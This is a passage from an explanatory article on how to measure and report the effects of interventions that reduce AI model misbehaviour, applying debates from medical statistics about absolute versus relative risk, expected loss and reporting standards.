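The chatbot project prevents five times as many cases, even though its pair of rates has the smaller risk difference in the earlier table of four interventions. The risk ratio ranks the chatbot project first, but only by luck, because it also ignores the number of episodes. With 1 million chatbot episodes instead of 10 million, the project would prevent only 5,000 cases and the coding agent would be the better choice, but both risk ratios would be unchanged.

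Severity can also reverse the order. If a case of misbehaviour by the coding agent does more than five times as much harm as one by the chatbot, the coding project prevents more harm.

Side effects are easiest to include with the number needed to treat and the number needed to harm. Suppose that each intervention makes the model wrongly refuse one extra request in every 50 episodes, so the number needed to harm is 50. The number needed to treat is 200 for the chatbot and 10 for the coding agent. Preventing one case therefore costs four wrongful refusals (200/50) in the chatbot but only a fifth of one (10/50) in the coding agent. If a refusal does w times as much harm as a case of misbehaviour, and cases are equally harmful in both products, the net benefit per month is

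Chatbot: 50,000 − 200,000w

Coding agent: 10,000 − 2,000w.

With w at 0.1, the chatbot project still has the larger net benefit, 30,000 compared with 9,800 for the coding project. With w at 0.25, the chatbot project's net benefit is zero and the coding project's is 9,500. The two projects have equal net benefit when w is about 0.2.

Sprenger and Stegenga derive the general rule from expected utility. Let H be the harm done by one case and c the cost of using the intervention in one episode, including its side effects. The expected harm per episode is p0·H without the intervention and p1·H + c with it, so the intervention is worth using exactly when

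p0 − p1 > c/H.

For the chatbot with w at 0.25, c/H is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5 percentage points. That equals the reduction in misbehaviour, so the project breaks even. One-off costs, such as a training run, are subtracted from the total benefit instead.

The risk ratio can't replace the difference in this rule, because the difference also depends on the baseline: p0 − p1 = p0 × (1 − risk ratio). If c/H is 0.5 percentage points, an intervention that halves misbehaviour is worth using only if the baseline rate is above 1%.

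### Predicting the effect in a new setting

The rule requires the difference in the setting where the developer will use the intervention, but published results usually come from other settings. In *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care*, Parkkinen (2025) accepts Sprenger and Stegenga's proof but argues that, because of this mismatch, the proof doesn't show that absolute measures are generally better for practical decisions.

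For example, suppose a developer's model misbehaves in 10% of deployed episodes, and two published results look relevant. Fine-tuning lowered misbehaviour from 20% to 12% in one model, and steering lowered it from 10% to 5% in another. If risk differences carry over to the developer's model, fine-tuning would lower its rate to 2% and steering would lower it to 5%. If risk ratios carry over instead, fine-tuning would lower it only to 6%, and steering would be slightly better at 5%.

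Parkkinen recommends estimating the baseline directly in the new setting and carrying over whichever measure should be least sensitive to the baseline, given what we know about the treatment. Together these give the treated rate, and subtracting the baseline gives the difference. The decision therefore still uses an absolute measure, even when a relative one was used to transfer the evidence. This is often easier than correcting a difference, which requires information about every other cause of the outcome that differs between the two settings. Estimating the baseline only requires counting outcomes, which a developer can do by monitoring the unmodified model if they can detect misbehaviour in deployment.

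Parkkinen shows that adopting an intervention is still correct when the carried-over difference is an overestimate, as long as the overestimate is smaller than the carried-over difference minus c/H. Suppose misbehaviour fell from 20% to 10% in a test, and c/H is 0.5 points. Adopting the intervention is then correct if the developer overestimates the reduction by less than 9.5 points. If the intervention also halves misbehaviour in deployment, where the baseline is 2%, the true reduction is one point and the overestimate is nine, so adopting it is correct. With a baseline of 0.8%, the true reduction is 0.4 points and the overestimate is 9.6, so adopting it is a mistake. The developer usually can't check this directly, because calculating the overestimate requires knowing the true difference.

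Using the risk difference also means valuing every percentage point equally, which Parkkinen gives as a reason to use the two risks themselves. If a regulator would suspend a product after 1,000 incidents in a month, a cut from 1,200 to 900 would prevent the suspension, but an equal cut from 5,000 to 4,700 would not.

### Explaining how an intervention works

A researcher who wants to understand an intervention needs a measure that would stay constant if their explanation were right. The risk ratio stays constant if fine-tuning makes the model ask permission, and so avoid misbehaviour, in a fixed share of tasks. The odds ratio stays constant if the intervention adds the same amount to the log-odds in every episode. Sprenger and Stegenga oppose using relative measures to make decisions, but grant that these measures may be useful for attributing outcomes to causes. Meder and co-authors connect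 absolute and relative risk reductions with causal Bayes nets, models that psychologists use to study how people learn about causes.

A test at a second baseline can distinguish the two explanations, but some baselines require far fewer episodes than others. After a fall from 40% to 20%, a stable risk ratio predicts that a baseline of 10% would fall to 5%, while a stable odds ratio predicts 4%. Telling these apart would take thousands of episodes. At a baseline of 80%, the predictions are 40% and 60%, and a hundred episodes would usually be enough. Even a clear result would leave other mechanisms possible, so the researcher should also count how often the model asks permission.

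### The dispute over absolute and relative reporting

Evaluators usually don't know which decision a reader will face. Medical researchers have long argued about which measures to report in that situation, partly because the choice of scale affects what doctors do.

The usual evidence for this effect is two 1992 experiments, both cited by Colnet and colleagues. Forrow, Taylor and Arnold found that doctors were more inclined to treat high blood pressure and high cholesterol when shown the relative reduction in deaths than when shown the absolute reduction. In *Measured enthusiasm*, Naylor, Chen and Strauss compared clinicians' ratings of a therapy's effectiveness when trial results were presented in different ways.

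Sprenger and Stegenga also describe a 1994 experiment in which Bobbio and colleagues asked doctors to choose between several drugs. Two of the options were actually the same drug, with the result of the same trial described in different ways. The rate of cardiac disease in that trial fell from 4.1% to 2.7%. Doctors were much more likely to prescribe the drug when this was described as a 34% relative reduction than when it was described as a reduction of 1.4 percentage points.

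The doctors didn't know the baseline, so they couldn't see that the figures matched, and their preference may not have been a mistake. Malenka and colleagues (1993) found better evidence of an error in an experiment with patients. The researchers described a 50% risk of dying within a year and a medicine that would halve it, then asked how many deaths the medicine would prevent among 100 people. Only 28.2% of patients gave the correct answer of 25, while 47.7% answered 50. Sprenger and Stegenga call this mistake the reference class fallacy. People apply the percentage to everyone treated, when it refers only to those who would otherwise have had the bad outcome. Someone who reads that steering "cut misbehaviour by 60%" could likewise think that it improved 60 episodes in every 100, when a fall from 10% to 4% would mean it improved only six.

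Sprenger and Stegenga conclude that medical researchers should always report absolute measures. Stegenga had argued in an earlier article that they should report relative measures only sometimes. Hoefer and Krauss (2021), in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, reply that researchers should normally report both. In their main example, a doctor tells a traveller that a vaccine lowers her chance of catching a rare disease by 1.2 percentage points, and she may well decline it. If she also hears that the vaccine cuts the risk by 80%, from 1.5% to 0.3%, she is more likely to take it, and she should, because the disease kills people or disables them for life.

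Stegenga (2022), in *Red herrings about relative measures*, answers that the example assumes a vaccine with almost no downsides. Any reduction is then worth having, and the absolute figure is enough to show one. If the vaccine has downsides, the traveller has to weigh them against the absolute reduction. He also objects to choosing a measure in order to lead patients to the decision that somebody else prefers.

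That is a good answer for the traveller, because 1.2 points is the reduction in her own risk. It works less well for another of Hoefer and Krauss's examples, an imaginary HIV vaccine that is 95% effective. Far fewer than 1% of the general population catch HIV, so the average absolute reduction is tiny and understates the benefit to somebody at high risk, who needs the relative reduction and their own baseline risk. Similarly, a developer whose customers mostly give a model risky tasks needs the relative reduction and the baseline for those tasks, not a result averaged over ordinary ones.

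The two sides also disagree about a trial of alendronate, a drug for weak bones. Hip fractures fell from 2% to 1% in the trial, and Stegenga used this result to illustrate how a 50% relative reduction can make a "barely effective" drug look impressive. Hoefer and Krauss object that the trial mainly studied spinal fractures, which fell from 15% to 8%. Stegenga replies that he was only illustrating a difference between measures, and that hip fractures were the most important clinical outcome. The drug roughly halved both kinds of fracture, but it reduced hip fractures by one percentage point and spinal fractures by seven. The hip result therefore matters more only if a hip fracture is more than seven times as bad as a spinal one, and neither relative nor absolute measures account for how bad each fracture is.

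Many medical papers give only relative measures. Sprenger and Stegenga cite a survey in which 75% of the sampled articles did so. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* ask authors to give absolute counts or rates before relative risks. But Stegenga cites a 2021 analysis of the six most-cited medical journals in which trials with yes-or-no outcomes reported absolute measures only about a third of the time, and even less often in the *New England Journal*.

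Anyone who reports both the difference and the risk ratio has, in effect, reported both rates. The difference equals p0 × (risk ratio − 1), so

p0 = difference / (risk ratio − 1),

unless the intervention had no effect. In the 1994 experiment, a drop of 1.4 points and a relative reduction of 34% imply a baseline of 1.4/0.34, or 4.1%. It is simpler, and avoids rounding errors, to state the two rates in the first place. That is also what Parkkinen recommends, because a reader can then compute whichever measure their decision needs.

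### Change in behaviour, undesired outcomes and expected loss

Two rates describe a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, but an intervention can change a model's responses in many other ways. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, an October 2026 paper by two risk specialists at a Spanish bank and an insurer, propose running the same task many times with and without a control and comparing the full distributions of responses. They keep three quantities separate:

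- The size of the change in behaviour, which they measure with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average relative entropy of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no response in common.
- The fall in the probability of undesired outcomes, both as a difference and as a share of the original probability.
- The fall in expected loss, where the expected loss is the sum of each response's probability times its cost.

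They illustrate the first two by asking a small Gemini model for the best music album ever. With moderately random word choice, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 responses. They then added sentences to discourage that answer. The table also includes a sentence they tested for other reasons.

| Information added | Responses naming the album | Change | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
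| The user loves music | 100% | +10 points | 0.05 |
| The album is overrated | 74% | −16 points | 0.03 |
| The user dislikes Pink Floyd | 18% | −72 points | 0.44 |
| The user dislikes the album | 0% | −90 points | 0.77 |

The first sentence made the undesired answer more common and the second made it rarer, yet the first produced the larger divergence. With 50 responses each, both changes are close to what sampling noise could produce. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that the divergence doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. The divergence is more useful for monitoring, where a developer compares this month's responses with last month's to notice any change, good or bad.

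The rate of undesired outcomes and the expected loss can also move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, an intervention lowers minor lapses from 9.9% to 5.5% of episodes but raises serious leaks from 0.1% to 0.5%, so misbehaviour overall falls from 10% to 6%. If a minor lapse costs 1 and a leak costs 100, the expected loss per episode rises from 0.20 to 0.56. A developer choosing between interventions should use the expected loss if somebody can defend the costs. If nobody can, reporting separate rates for lapses and leaks at least lets readers apply their own costs.

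Rare outcomes limit how well we can estimate all three quantities. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model that the user disliked the album and used the most random sampling setting they tested, they saw seven different answers in 50 responses and 11 in 300. A rare response with a very large loss could be missing from either sample, and the estimated loss would then leave it out.

### What a report needs to contain

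A single effect measure doesn't determine the two rates it compares. A reduction of six points could be a fall from 10% to 4% or from 90% to 84%, and a 60% reduction could start from any baseline above zero. A report should therefore give the number of cases and episodes for the intervention and its contrast, separately for each training run. The next table gives an invented example for a fine-tuned model and a control trained for equally long on neutral data.

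| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 198 of 2,000 | 214 of 2,000 | 188 of 2,000 | 600 of 6,000 |
| Fine-tuned | 96 of 2,000 | 61 of 2,000 | 83 of 2,000 | 240 of 6,000 |

The totals give rates of 10% and 4%, from which a reader can compute any of the effect measures defined earlier. The separate runs are needed to estimate the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.6 points. Researchers who publish only the best of the three fine-tuned models should say so.

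The report also has to describe the contrast and the test cases in enough detail for others to reproduce them, including how the authors found the cases and whether they adjusted them until the original model misbehaved. Small details of the set-up can affect the result. In the album experiment with the most random word choice, the model still named the unwanted album in 2 of 50 responses when the user had stated the dislike in a separate, earlier message. When the dislike was in the same prompt as the question, none of 300 responses named it.

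Readers also need to know exactly which event was measured and how responses were scored. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the same model to classify a borrower's risk and explain its answer. Some responses began with the wrong category and corrected it a few lines later. These responses counted as errors when only the first category was scored, but every answer to that prompt was correct when each response was read to the end. If a language model did the scoring, the report should include its error rates for each model it judged.

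Counts for each kind of test case let readers recalculate the effect for their own mix of tasks, and can reveal opposite effects like those in Gringras's scaffolding study. If both models answered the same prompts, the paper should also include the paired results, since the totals don't show how many cases the intervention prevented and how many it caused. The most useful addition is a file with one row per episode, listing the prompt, run, model and outcome. With that file, a reader who cares about whole conversations can regroup results counted by prompt.
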